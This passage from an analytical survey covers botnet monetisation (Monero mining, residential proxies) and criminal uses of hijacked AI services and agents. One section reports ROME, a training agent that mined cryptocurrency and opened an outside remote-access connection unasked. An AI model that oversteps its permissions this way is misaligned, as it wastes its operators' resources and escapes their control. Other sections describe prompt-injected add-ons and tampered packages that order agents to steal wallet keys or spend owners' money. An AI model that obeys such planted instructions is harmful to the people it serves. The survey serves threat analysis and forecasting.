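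The ten largest campaigns received about 60% of the monero, and one that the researchers named Freebuf received 22%, worth about $20 million. About nine in ten campaigns received less than 100 monero each. Entry was easy because ready-made Monero miners cost an average of $35 on underground forums. The number of people attempting a scheme is therefore a poor guide to what a typical entrant earns.

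Freebuf also provides rare data on earnings per machine. One mining pool banned two of Freebuf's wallets and told the researchers how many network addresses had mined for each. The first wallet had received 362.6 monero from 5,352 addresses, and the second 1,283.7 monero from 8,099. That is about 0.07 and 0.16 monero per address, or roughly $8 and $19 at the campaign's average price. These figures aren't directly comparable with the $1.80 per device that the Mirai makers earned from advertising fraud, because an address is not the same as a machine and the mining may have lasted for months. They suggest, though, that an infected PC left mining for long enough could earn several times the price of buying access to it.

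### What made mining harder

Pools are an obvious place to stop illicit mining because their operators can see thousands of machines working for one account, but operators have often been reluctant to act. In 2013, one pool blocked the account of a botnet called HitmanUK. The botnet attacked the pool's server and stopped everyone from mining for several hours, and the pool operator restored the account. When Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported wallets to the largest pools, some pools refused to ban them, and Freebuf's operators moved to another pool after being banned.

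Changes to Monero's mining algorithm, which its developers made to keep out specialised chips, may have done more damage to mining botnets. After each change, an operator had to update the miner on every infected machine, and a customer of a pay-per-install service had to buy new installations. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that 72% of campaigns had stopped by the time of the April 2018 change, 89% by October and 96% by March 2019. They attribute most of this to the changes, but the percentages include campaigns that had already ended for other reasons, and Monero's price fell sharply over the same period.

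Monero stopped regularly changing its mining formula in November 2019, when it adopted RandomX, which was designed to run best on ordinary processors. RandomX was meant to help people mine on their own home computers, but it also let botnet operators mine Monero for years without updating their software.

Some web pages also mined cryptocurrency, using a script that ran on the visitor's processor while the page was open. Most of these sites depended on Coinhive, a service that supplied the script and took a share of the coins, and this kind of mining shrank after Coinhive closed in March 2019. Bijmans (2025), in *Measuring Cybercrime*, found a much larger and better organised version on hijacked internet routers, which inserted mining scripts into the web pages that passed through them. A criminal who controlled a router could use the processors of everyone browsing through it without infecting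 their computers.

### Mining in 2025 and 2026

Criminals now commonly add mining to other crimes. In 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported new activity by Prometei, a botnet that mines Monero and steals passwords. *New Malicious Campaign Delivers Vidar Stealer and Monero Crypto Miner* (Poireault, 2026) describes attackers who install a password stealer and a miner together. This fits the economics of 2013, since the operator pays once for an infection and earns from two assets.

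Mining botnets have moved towards servers, which have faster processors than home PCs and are rarely switched off. In October 2026, Markovic reported a mining botnet made up mostly of servers that run AI tools (*Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*). Monero's price has also risen, to more than $400 in November 2025. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's income estimate ends in early 2019, so it can't show whether the trade is larger now. The same machine would earn more than it did then if the price had risen faster than the number of competing miners.

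### Stantinko changes trades

Stantinko is an example of one network moving between these businesses. Its operators had been active since at least 2012 and had infected about half a million computers, mainly in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 2017 ESET reported that the operators installed browser extensions that inserted advertisements into the pages victims visited. According to SecurityBrief Asia's *ESET uncovers stealthy Stantinko malware's click fraud prowess* (2017), the operators received advertisers' money for the traffic they sent to those advertisements. They also created fake Facebook accounts that could like pictures and pages, and used infected machines to guess website passwords, probably to sell them.

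By August 2018 the operators were also distributing a module that mined Monero. It was a heavily modified version of a free mining program, so others had already done most of the work. The module downloaded the code for the mining algorithm from a server each time it ran, which let the operators adapt to Monero's changes or switch to another coin without reinstalling anything. To keep the owner from noticing, it paused when a laptop ran on battery or when the user opened the tool that lists running programs. It also suspended rival miners on the same machine.

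ESET gives no income figure and does not make clear whether click fraud continued alongside mining. It dates the module to at least August 2018, when Monero was worth roughly $100, down from a peak of nearly $500 that January. The operators may have started earlier, but they kept mining through 2019 at even lower prices. With half a million machines already under their control, they evidently did not need a high price to keep mining.

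Other operators have made similar changes. Sophos (2020) found that the group behind the Kingminer botnet started with backdoors and tools for flooding websites with traffic, and later moved to mining. In November 2020 the security company Intezer reported a Linux program that turned servers into proxies, and linked it to Stantinko.

### Why a household address is worth money

Websites can see every visitor's network address. Data centres own their addresses in large blocks, so a website that notices an automated visitor from one can block the whole range. Household addresses are much harder to block. As CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026) explains, they belong to broadband providers, are scattered across many ranges, and are also used by real people. A shop that blocks one may turn away a customer.

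A proxy address stays useful longer than Storm's spamming addresses did, because websites are less willing to block their customers' home connections than mail servers were to block spammers. An address also shows roughly where its user lives. Companies use residential proxies to compare prices or check advertisements in other countries, and a thief with a stolen card can use one to appear to be shopping from the cardholder's city.

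Some people rent out their connections knowingly. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes apps that offer a reward or a premium feature in exchange for unused bandwidth. According to CrowdSec, Bright Data, one of the largest proxy companies, lets app developers offer users a choice between advertisements, payment and sharing their connection. Other households never really agree to share theirs. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists off-brand electronics, streaming boxes, browser extensions and pirated games among the products that carry proxy software. Customers usually can't tell a willing household's connection from a hijacked one, so a botnet operator can easily sell to companies that also have legitimate suppliers.

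Criminals can also collect the payments that bandwidth-sharing apps offer to willing households. In 2021 Cisco's Talos research group described attackers who installed these apps on victims' computers and kept the rewards. The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reports the same scheme on hijacked television boxes, with more than 100,000 active on a typical day. The company behind the app finds the buyers and pays the account holder, so the botnet operator doesn't need to run a shop or find customers. This resembles the 9Hits case, except that the reward is money.

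### The first large count of proxies

Botnet operators were reselling their victims' internet connections before the term "residential proxy" existed. In June 2011 the security company Kaspersky reported that the operators of the TDSS botnet were charging about $100 a month for anonymous internet access through infected PCs.

Mi, Feng and colleagues made the first large measurement of residential proxies in *Resident Evil* (2019). They bought access to commercial proxy services and sent requests through them to their own websites. Each request arrived from a different household, so they could record the proxy's IP address. They found about six million addresses in more than 230 countries and territories.

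The providers said that households had joined willingly, but Mi and colleagues examined the devices behind the addresses and concluded that many were probably compromised, including household gadgets whose owners could hardly have installed an app. They also matched the addresses against security logs and found links to phishing and malware hosting. The study counts addresses, not income or machines, and one household can have several addresses over time. It is useful to forecasters mainly because it shows that by 2019 a large market open to ordinary customers could absorb hijacked connections, years before the best-known attack botnets began selling to it.

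### Glupteba's shops and 911 S5's accounts

In December 2021 Google sued two Russian men whom it accused of running Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers. Its malware stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and turned victims' machines into proxies. Google's complaint also described online shops that sold what the botnet produced. One sold access to stolen Google accounts, another sold payment cards for buying advertisements, and a third, AWMProxy, sold access to victims' internet connections. AWMProxy had outlasted its first supplier, the TDSS botnet, which journalists and researchers linked to it in 2011.

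Google disrupted the control servers and later said that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. It did not estimate the shops' income.

In May 2024, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of YunHe Wang, a Chinese national whose indictment alleges that he received about $99 million from selling access to infected home computers between 2018 and July 2022. According to the department, he and others infected the computers by distributing free programs for private browsing and bundling malware with pirated software. The proxy service he is accused of running, 911 S5, operated from 2014 to July 2022 and offered access to more than 19 million IP addresses, over 600,000 of them in the United States.

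That is about $22 million a year, or $60,000 a day, for a single service. The service's total exceeds the $58 million that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found for every Monero campaign they could trace over four and a half years. The first figure is a prosecutor's allegation and the second is a lower bound from payment records, but the gap suggests that by around 2020 a home computer's IP address was worth more than its processor to an operator who could find enough customers.

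Those customers allegedly gained far more than Wang did. The department linked the addresses to 560,000 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits during the pandemic, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. Wang's alleged revenue was less than 2% of those losses. The benefits programs suddenly created demand for the addresses, which nobody could have foreseen by examining the infected PCs because their addresses were the same before the pandemic as during it.

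### Aisuru and Kimwolf move from attacks to proxies

Security companies first noticed Aisuru, a botnet of routers, security cameras and similar devices, in August 2024. It became known for record-breaking floods of traffic, including one of nearly 30 trillion bits a second in October 2025. That month the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that its operators had updated the malware so that they could rent the devices to residential proxy companies. He estimated that the botnet had at least 700,000 devices.

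The move makes business sense. Record attacks attract the attention of police and internet providers, and defenders can use each one to identify infected devices. A proxy uses only a little bandwidth, so the household may never notice, and customers pay continuously. The operators could use the same devices for both attacks and proxies, so they needed no new victims.

Kimwolf, a related botnet, had infected about 1.8 million devices by December 2025, mostly Android television boxes. The Chinese research group XLab found that more than 96% of the commands sent by the botnet's operators concerned proxy services, though this figure doesn't directly measure income. In January 2026 the company Synthient reported that the operators sold proxy bandwidth, app installations and attacks, with an asking price of about $1,400 a month for unlimited bandwidth.

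Aisuru and Popa both supplied an existing market for proxy connections. *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs, 2026) describes a network that had relayed traffic through millions of television boxes for four years. Researchers at several security companies concluded that it was linked to NetNut, a proxy provider owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Unlike Aisuru, Popa appears to have been used only for proxying from the start. Television boxes that rent out connections also pose as phones and click on advertisements on AI-generated websites, according to an analysis that Krebs reported in July 2026.

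### Did demand for AI training data feed the market?

Companies that train AI models need large quantities of text and images, and many websites now block automated collection. Residential proxies help collectors avoid these blocks, so AI training has plausibly affected the proxy market. The evidence supports some effect but isn't enough to establish its size.

The most direct evidence linking AI data collection to the proxy trade comes from sellers and from people trying to stop them. Alarum reported revenue of about $13 million for the third quarter of 2025, roughly 80% more than a year earlier, and credited customers who collect data for AI. Experts whom Krebs interviewed about Aisuru that October said a glut of proxies was feeding data collection for AI projects. The same month, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three suppliers of data or proxies, including AWMProxy, the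 shop from the Glupteba case. It accused them of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit's claims are allegations, and Alarum had a reason to tell investors that it was benefiting from AI.

CrowdSec found one network collecting web pages through 51,000 home IP addresses, and Dutch IT Channel's *Infoblox* (2026) reports double-digit growth in residential proxy traffic, but neither finding identifies AI companies as the customers.

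The market for resold connections predates the rush for AI training data that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so that rush cannot have created it. TDSS was selling connections in 2011, 911 S5 opened in 2014, and Mi and colleagues counted six million addresses in 2019. AI probably enlarged a market that fraud and ordinary web scraping had already built. The extra demand may have mattered to operators such as Aisuru's, because scraping needs many addresses and a lot of bandwidth, and a botnet of 700,000 devices can supply both.

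### Google's action against IPIDEA

In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy business it described as one of the world's largest. Google found that the same people controlled at least a dozen apparently separate proxy and private-browsing brands. They paid app developers to include software that turned users' devices into proxies, and Google identified more than 600 Android apps connected to the network. In one week that month, Google saw more than 550 groups it tracks, including criminals and spies, using IPIDEA's addresses.

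Google obtained court orders to take down web addresses that the network used to control devices and sell its services. It also set Android's built-in protection to warn users about the apps and remove them. Google said these steps reduced the number of available devices by millions. It also said that IPIDEA's software had helped recruit devices for BADBOX 2.0, Aisuru and Kimwolf.

The effect on prices and income is harder to judge. Google's figure covers IPIDEA's supply, and customers could move to other sellers. GreedyRat's 100,000 devices and the traffic growth Infoblox reported in June both came after the action, so the wider business survived it. The case also showed that many brands shared a supplier, much as Levchenko and colleagues had found a few banks behind many spam shops. Counting brands would have made the market look more competitive, and harder to disrupt, than it was.

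The table gives the earliest case mentioned above for each path.

| Path | First sighting | Asset | Payer | Measured income | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | June 2011 | Processor and the owner's electricity | Bitcoin network, in new coins that people buy on exchanges | At least $118,000 for ten operations, to November 2013 | Huang and others traced pool payments on the blockchain |
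| Monero mining | 2014 | Processor and the owner's electricity | Monero network, in new coins | About $58 million for 2,235 campaigns, to early 2019 | Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected the payments that pools published |
| Monero mining by Stantinko | August 2018 | Processors of PCs already used for click fraud | Monero network, in new coins | None | ESET analysed the mining module |
| Proxy resale by TDSS and Glupteba | 2011 | Home connections and their addresses | Proxy customers | None; TDSS's operators charged about $100 a month | Kaspersky and Google investigated the botnets |
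| Proxy resale by 911 S5 | 2014 | Home PCs' connections and addresses | Proxy customers, including fraudsters | About $99 million, 2018 to July 2022 | US indictment |
| Bandwidth-sharing rewards | 2021 | Home connections | Companies that run the apps | None | Cisco Talos analysed attacks; researchers counted GreedyRat's devices |
| Proxy resale by Aisuru and Kimwolf | 2025 | Connections of routers, cameras and television boxes | Proxy companies and their customers | None; Kimwolf's operators asked about $1,400 a month for unlimited bandwidth | Krebs, XLab and Synthient examined the botnets |

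## What has been done with hijacked AI services and agents

People who hijack AI services have mostly tried to make money the way botnet operators do, by reselling access, mining cryptocurrency and stealing passwords. Since 2024 researchers have also found criminals running their own agents, and a few cases in which an outsider repurposed someone else's working agent. News stories tend to call all of these hijacked agents. The distinction matters for forecasting because a criminal who installs his own agent on a stolen server has repurposed the server, not an agent.

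Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell security products. They see attacks on their customers and on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to study attackers, but they rarely see a buyer or a payment. Honeypots also record attempts that may have failed everywhere else. These companies gain from describing attacks as new, large and aimed at AI. Their dates, files and request counts deserve more trust than their claims about the criminals' motives, and much more than their predictions.

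### Selling other people's access to models

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an attack in which someone used stolen cloud credentials to try to reach Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account. Sysdig concluded that the attackers meant to sell this access to other criminals while the account's owner paid, but it did not observe a sale. Its widely repeated figure of $46,000 a day is a worst-case estimate of the victim's bill, not of the attackers' income.

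In September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that attackers' requests to models had risen tenfold during July, and that the number of network addresses involved had doubled over the first half of the year. Some attackers had begun trying to enable models that the account's owner had never turned on. Sysdig linked part of the demand to sanctioned countries, where people cannot simply open an account with an American provider. The trade was only a few months old, so it could still have been very small after growing tenfold.

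In 2024 the security company Permiso let attackers find a decoy key to Amazon's model service. Krebs reported that within two days they had used it to generate more than 75,000 model replies, almost all of them sexual role-play. Somebody was apparently running a chat service on other people's accounts. If its users paid, the outside money in this trade came from ordinary people who wanted conversations that the models' developers restrict.

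In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit accusing a group of using customers' stolen keys to access its AI services. According to Microsoft, the group resold the access along with tools for making images that the services would normally refuse to produce. These are allegations, but Microsoft could see far more than a honeypot can because it ran the services and had its own logs.

A year later, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) described an open storefront that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took PayPal and cryptocurrency. Cohen and Fogel, who work for the company Pillar Security, traced it to a person using the alias "Hecker". They found that the business had three linked parts: computers that looked for exposed AI services, computers that checked within hours whether a service was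 worth having, and the storefront.

This is the most complete monetization path in the AI cases, with an asset, advertised prices and two ways to collect payment. The shop's revenue and number of customers are unknown. Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, but that count is weak evidence of either. It also covers more than one group. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign focused on the servers that connect models to company tools. It isn't clear how much of the shop's stock came from the kind of server the honeypots imitated. Many exposed servers run free models that anyone can download, but the shop sold commercial ones, which seem likelier to have come from stolen keys.

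Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, took this operation as confirmation of Sysdig's early prediction that criminals would commercialise the practice, and called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". The prediction came true, but Morin's evidence for the market is largely Cohen and Fogel's, so the two reports amount to about one observation. Resale is certainly a sighted path. The groups that Permiso and Microsoft described probably make it an established one, although the evidence that several groups sold access is much better than the evidence that they made a profit.

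Some people using such access may not know where it comes from. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes an experiment published by the SANS Internet Storm Center. A researcher put a decoy model server on the internet. Strangers relabelled it with the names of sought-after models and added it to directories of "free" services for developers. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent its conversation history. The title overstates the result, since the server belonged to the researcher and not to a thief. But whoever runs such a server can read what it receives, so a seller of cheap model access could, in principle, also make money from customers' data.

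### Mining on servers that run AI

Cryptocurrency miners have hijacked servers that run AI tools and used them as ordinary computers. The largest case is PoeLLM, a botnet whose operators hid the address of their control server in a poem. *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (Kenney, 2026) summarises the findings of Black Lotus Labs, the research group at the network company Lumen. The group first noticed an infected machine in June 2026. The botnet peaked later that month at nearly 2,200 servers, with up to 800 active on a given day, and had infected 3,400 by October. The operators used the servers mostly to mine cryptocurrency and infect more machines.

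These counts are better evidence than honeypot figures, because a network company can watch real infected machines contacting their controller. Most of the servers ran outdated versions of AI tools such as Ollama, which lets people run models on their own hardware, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to paid models. Others ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF and has nothing to do with AI. This suggests that the operators wanted any badly protected server and that many such servers in 2026 happened to be running AI tools.

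*When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a similar, smaller case, which the security firm Darktrace investigated at one company. On 12 June 2026, the company's AI gateway downloaded mining software, and a few minutes later it began contacting a mining pool. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the machine was shut down soon afterwards. The gateway had permission to use the company's paid models, which is the access LLMjackers sell, but the intruder is only known to have used it for mining.

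The case doesn't show that mining pays better than resale. The intruder may never have realised what the machine was, since automated attacks commonly install a miner on whatever they reach. The next day, attempts to list and call AI models from a second account at the same company failed. Arribas Lopez found too little evidence to connect the two events.

Neither case took advantage of specialized AI hardware. Gateways only forward requests, so they don't need powerful graphics processors. The software on Darktrace's gateway is best known for mining Monero, which suits ordinary processors. Servers that generate images usually do have good graphics processors, and at least one botnet, NadMesh, has ranked them among its top targets. So far, NadMesh has focused more on collecting passwords than on mining.

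### Credentials and keys

The NadMesh botnet appeared in early July 2026. *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* is by QiAnXin XLab, the Chinese research group that had earlier studied Kimwolf. Its researchers obtained the botnet's control software, so they could see what the operators recorded about each victim. The control panel counts distinct Amazon access keys and lists AI models, exploitable agent tools and credentials for clusters of company servers. The software also tracks what share of attempted infections succeed.

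XLab infers "clear commercial intent" from this. That is reasonable, since sales-style statistics have little use outside selling, but it doesn't show that the operators made any money. XLab describes no sale or use of the keys, and the botnet was still at an early stage. The operators seem to have been building up a stock of access to sell. Model access could go to a shop like the one Cohen and Fogel found, and cloud accounts could go to miners or data thieves.

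XLab presents NadMesh as a botnet for "the AI service era", and its operators did prioritize AI services when choosing where to look, but their attack traffic was more conventional. According to the news site Forkast, servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol accounted for 0.78% of the attack traffic that researchers observed, compared with 30.31% for Docker, which runs packaged software on servers, and 22.28% for the software-building tool Jenkins. The operators seem to have hoped to find AI services, but the traffic indicates that most of the available machines were elsewhere. Both the operators' priorities and the available targets could change quickly. Forkast also reports that the number of Model Context Protocol services reachable from the internet rose from 12,520 in late April to over 21,000 in early May 2026.

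Another 2026 botnet explicitly gave AI keys top priority. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) is based on the criminals' archive, which they had left open to the internet since May. In one day in August, ThreatDown's researchers copied 4.3 gigabytes from it without altering anything. The files date from October 2024 to August 2026 and describe two linked businesses. One distributed counterfeit cryptocurrency wallet apps, and the other ran a botnet that installed an AI agent on every server it infected.

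The criminals used Hermes Agent, a free and publicly available program. They left its code unchanged but replaced its role description with 39 lines of their own, which made keys to AI services and other credentials the priority. They then sent the agent tasks over Telegram, and a language model turned each task into commands for the server, according to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026). Clues in the files suggest that they were in Costa Rica, but nobody has identified them.

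An archive like this is strong evidence of what criminals built, because they weren't performing for an observer, but weaker evidence of what they earned. The wallet business had an obvious way to make money, since a counterfeit wallet can steal the coins of anyone who trusts it. The group also said it wanted to collect AI keys, and others sell such keys, so it is a fairly safe guess that the group sold some.

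### Using someone else's model to think

Attackers can also use an exposed model themselves instead of selling access to it. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who used one to run an automated hacking tool. On 12 June 2026 the tool connected to a model server that Sysdig could observe, and it stayed for about eight and a half hours. It returned two days later for about six and a half more. The connections came from home internet lines in India. At each stage of a practice attack, the tool sent the model a description of the situation and let it decide what to do. These requests contained the tool's full instructions, so Sysdig could see how the whole tool was designed.

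The tool asked for at least seven models by name, including three commercial products that a server of this type cannot supply. Clark concludes that the tool's author built it to work with paid services and then pointed it at a free server to avoid the cost. He compares the exposed server with the metered access it replaced, and the best guide to the server's value is what the author would otherwise have paid for that access.

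The server's owner was the only victim. Every target was on a private practice network, part of which apparently belonged to a site where people train as security testers, and the tool's author was still rewriting parts of it during the day. Clark accepts that the purpose is unclear but argues that attack tools can now be developed using stolen computing power, and this limited claim seems right. Zenity Labs, a second company, had seen something similar. It reported that on 19 March 2026 somebody connected to an exposed model and gave it all 150 tools in HexStrike AI, a freely available kit that lets an agent carry out security tests and attacks.

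Reasoning stolen to run attack tools doesn't fit the definition of a monetization path, because nobody buys it. It lowers the cost of another scheme. Criminals eventually began selling each other the proxies that lowered the cost of spam, so they could plausibly start selling stolen reasoning for attack tools next. Sellers of model access may already be supplying it without knowing.

The security company Symantec published the most widely reported case of this kind in October 2026. Its honeypot, posing as an unprotected AI service, received the complete instructions of an agent whose operators evidently thought they had found a real model. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the agent was supposed to use the model to find new targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000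 steps without a person's approval. The instructions included about 74 tools.

All of this describes what the operators intended. The honeypot executed nothing, so Symantec saw no theft or mining, and 100,000 is a limit the operators wrote down, not a count of actions. Markovic adds that a second request arrived a day later from a different address, with a script for installing Monero-mining software, apparently on camera servers. The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests in all, but most came from people or programs checking what the service was or trying stolen keys.

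If the agent worked as designed, the owner of the hijacked model would have paid for the planning, and the owner of a camera server somewhere else would have paid for the mining. Symantec's researchers said that none of the individual techniques was new. The new element was having one agent do the whole job, which makes illicit mining cheaper to run but doesn't add a new source of income.

### Agents as hired hands

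Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, gives the best view of a criminal working with an agent. Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs, dated 19 March to 21 April 2026, in which a Russian-speaking man known online as "bandcampro" gave orders to Google's Gemini CLI. Fadilpašić reported on the same hacker's botnet, which consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic.

He delegated the technical work to the agent. He typed requests in ordinary Russian, for instance asking which machines were online or what interesting files one of them held, and the agent carried them out. When security products began blocking his old control system, the agent set up a replacement in six minutes. Over the month, he wrote 11% of the words in the logs and the agent wrote the rest.

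The agent also made 59 suggestions without being asked, by Trend Micro's count. One was to use a hijacked computer that was sitting idle, so the agent had, on a very small scale, proposed a new use for a hijacked machine. It did so because its user had already told it to run a botnet, and any competent assistant would have noticed the idle machine. Still, an agent can suggest a new use that the criminal hadn't thought of, and criminals who lack ideas can now ask an agent for them.

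The logs contain plans and partial successes but no record of income. He guessed the passwords of a few website administrators with the agent's help. He discussed a telephone scheme to cheat elderly Americans and Canadians out of cryptocurrency. He also tried to enter a company's network with one person's stolen passwords, but failed when the session grew so long that the model lost track of the task. The agent refused to write a self-spreading program, and when he could not get around a refusal, he generally moved on. A botnet of eight computers is hard to reconcile with Trend Micro's conclusion that criminal success now depends on imagination and no longer on skill.

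CloudSEK, another security company, examined files from an attacker's working directory, including transcripts of sessions in which he directed a fleet of agents through Telegram. The agents mainly attacked cryptocurrency businesses and, according to CloudSEK, supplied him with stolen credentials, cryptocurrency wallet keys, and mining revenue. This is the only one of the cases from 2026 in which researchers described the operator receiving income. The wallet keys may well have been worth more than the mining revenue, but most of what he collected was not yet cash, because someone still had to use the keys to withdraw funds.

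Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to steal credentials, copy databases and plan fraud over internet telephone lines. The telephone fraud was still only a plan, as it was in bandcampro's case. Other attackers who run their own agents may not be after money. The Hacker News mentions a July 2026 operation in which somebody used Hermes Agent, the same program as in CARBONATO, to break into systems at Thailand's finance ministry.

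### ROME mines without being asked

ROME, an agent built at Alibaba, is the only one on record that appears to have begun mining cryptocurrency by itself. *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report on its training, describes the episode in a couple of paragraphs.

The team discovered the behaviour through security alerts rather than by watching the model. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it resembling cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the alert times with records of the agent's activity. The traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it. It had used graphics processors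 intended for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address.

The alerts matched the logs, which is good evidence that the agent's actions produced the traffic, and its tasks did not call for mining. Why the agent did this is much less clear. The report does not identify a coin, a wallet or an amount, so it is unclear whether anyone could have collected the proceeds. The team calls the episodes "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives a reward for completing tasks, but mining would not obviously have helped the agent complete its tasks.

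There are more mundane explanations for the mining. The team drew training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and from system-administration exercises on developer forums, and that material could easily have included mining commands. Or the agent may have run software that contained a miner. In either case, ROME would seem more careless than profit-seeking, though the wasted processor time would cost the same. The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden hazards, along with examples of an agent handling them safely.

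The report does not give the rate at which this happened, so forecasters have only one case to work with. It does show that an agent with processors and an internet connection can start mining without a criminal's involvement, unlike an infected PC.

### Owners who use their own agents for spam and advertising

Documented cases of people using agents for spam are scarce, even though spam was the first big business for botnets and language models write it well. The closest is AkiraBot, which the security company SentinelOne described in April 2025. It used an OpenAI model to write a different advertisement for each website it visited, promoting dubious search-ranking services. It had posted to at least 80,000 sites since September 2024, but SentinelOne could not count how many customers the advertisements brought in. AkiraBot was not an agent, because it was a conventional program that used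 a model to write text and did not choose its own steps.

Bandcampro is a different kind of near miss. Before the botnet logs, Trend Micro had published an account of how he used AI to play an invented person and write posts for an online community he had kept going for five years. The AI did the work of a spammer's copywriter, and his income came from exploiting that audience to steal cryptocurrency.

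The lack of cases may mean that an agent is unnecessary. A program like AkiraBot can send advertisements cheaply, and a company that receives them cannot tell whether an agent planned each step. Email providers and advertising networks would be the ones to notice a change, but they classify messages by content and clicks by pattern, not by whether an agent produced them. The lack of cases is therefore not evidence that owners aren't trying.

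### How many deployed agents have outsiders taken over?

Most of the cases above fail the test. LLMjackers took access to models, not agents. PoeLLM's operators took servers. Bandcampro and the people behind CARBONATO supplied the agent themselves. ROME was not yet deployed, and no outsider was giving it orders. The coding agent sent its session to the decoy server because its user had chosen a free service.

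In the remaining two cases, an outsider tried to profit by giving orders to an agent that was already working for someone else. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. These versions instructed AI coding assistants already installed on developers' computers to look for cryptocurrency wallets and passwords. The stolen data was posted on public pages of the code-sharing site GitHub, where the cloud security company Wiz found more than a thousand working GitHub access tokens. The attack had many victims, but the assistants may have contributed little, because the tampered software also collected credentials without their help. No one has shown what the attackers earned.

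The other case, from 2026, is a scam aimed at agents directly. Two security researchers, Yash Somalkar and Dan Regalado, described an add-on that instructed any agent using it to store the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency wallet without protection and to spend the owner's money on worthless tokens. The person behind it promoted the add-on through an account that posed as an AI agent on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It is unclear how many agents obeyed. This is the only case in the record in which the attacker targeted an agent's authority to pay. In the others, attackers wanted things they could equally have found on an ordinary server.

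The tally below lists each case in only one row. Symantec described an agent that belonged to the attackers but ran on other people's models, so that case appears under models.

| Kind of repurposing | Cases | Who described them | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to someone else's model | 4 | Sysdig, Permiso, Microsoft, Cohen and Fogel | Shop and prices seen; takings unknown |
| Running an attacker's tool on someone else's model | 3 | Zenity Labs, Clark, Symantec | None seen; the attacker saves money |
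| Mining on servers that run AI | 2 | Kenney, Arribas Lopez | Mining seen; amounts unknown |
| Collecting credentials from AI servers | 1 | QiAnXin XLab | Inferred |
| Attackers working through their own agents | 4 | ThreatDown, Trend Micro, CloudSEK, Unit 42 | Mining revenue in CloudSEK's case; otherwise inferred or planned |
| Owners using their own agents for spam or advertising | 0 | AkiraBot is the nearest case | Not applicable |
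| An agent mining unasked | 1 | *Let It Flow* | None shown |
| An outsider taking over a deployed agent | 2 | Wiz; Somalkar and Regalado | None shown |

Two out of 17 is a count of published reports, and the true share could be quite different. Companies choose what to publish, and cryptomining on a hijacked server no longer makes news unless the server runs AI. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the honeypots behind several of these cases imitated model servers and so attracted people who wanted models. A decoy that could catch someone taking over a working agent would need a mailbox, a customer database and perhaps a budget, and it would have to look as though a real business depended on it. Without such decoys, researchers can easily miss an agent that sends one extra email or changes one extra record for an outsider.

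## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Researchers and journalists have listed what criminals could do with captured computers since at least 2002, and in 2018 researchers published a similar list for AI. Enough time has passed to compare nine such texts with how people later made money. Four of the nine tried to look ahead. The others mostly described what criminals were already doing, which does not count as foresight.

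### How to score an old forecast

A text gets credit only for ways to profit that weren't yet established when it was written. Spam was already a well-known botnet business by 2009, so a list from that year gets no credit for including it.

The author must also have named both an asset and a source of money. It is easy to write that a million computers could do a lot of calculation, but a defender needs to know who would pay for the result. Five marks cover the possibilities:

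- Foreseen: the author named the asset and the source of money while the path was still hypothetical.
- Early: the author described the path from one or a few real cases, before several groups were earning from it.
- Half: the author named the asset or the technique, but nobody who would pay.
- Missed: the author left out a path that criminals took up later.
- A dash: several groups were already earning from the path, so there was nothing left to forecast.

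Few authors label their forecasts, so this section classifies claims by their wording. It counts a claim as a forecast if it describes what attackers "could" do, and as a description if it says what they are doing. This rule is slightly generous to authors, because some may have written "could" about things that were already happening out of sight.

Forecasters can also predict uses that never make money. These errors are harder to check because failed schemes leave few traces. A prediction counts as wrong if its deadline has passed, or ten years have gone by, without a documented case of anyone making money from the predicted use.

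### A million captured computers

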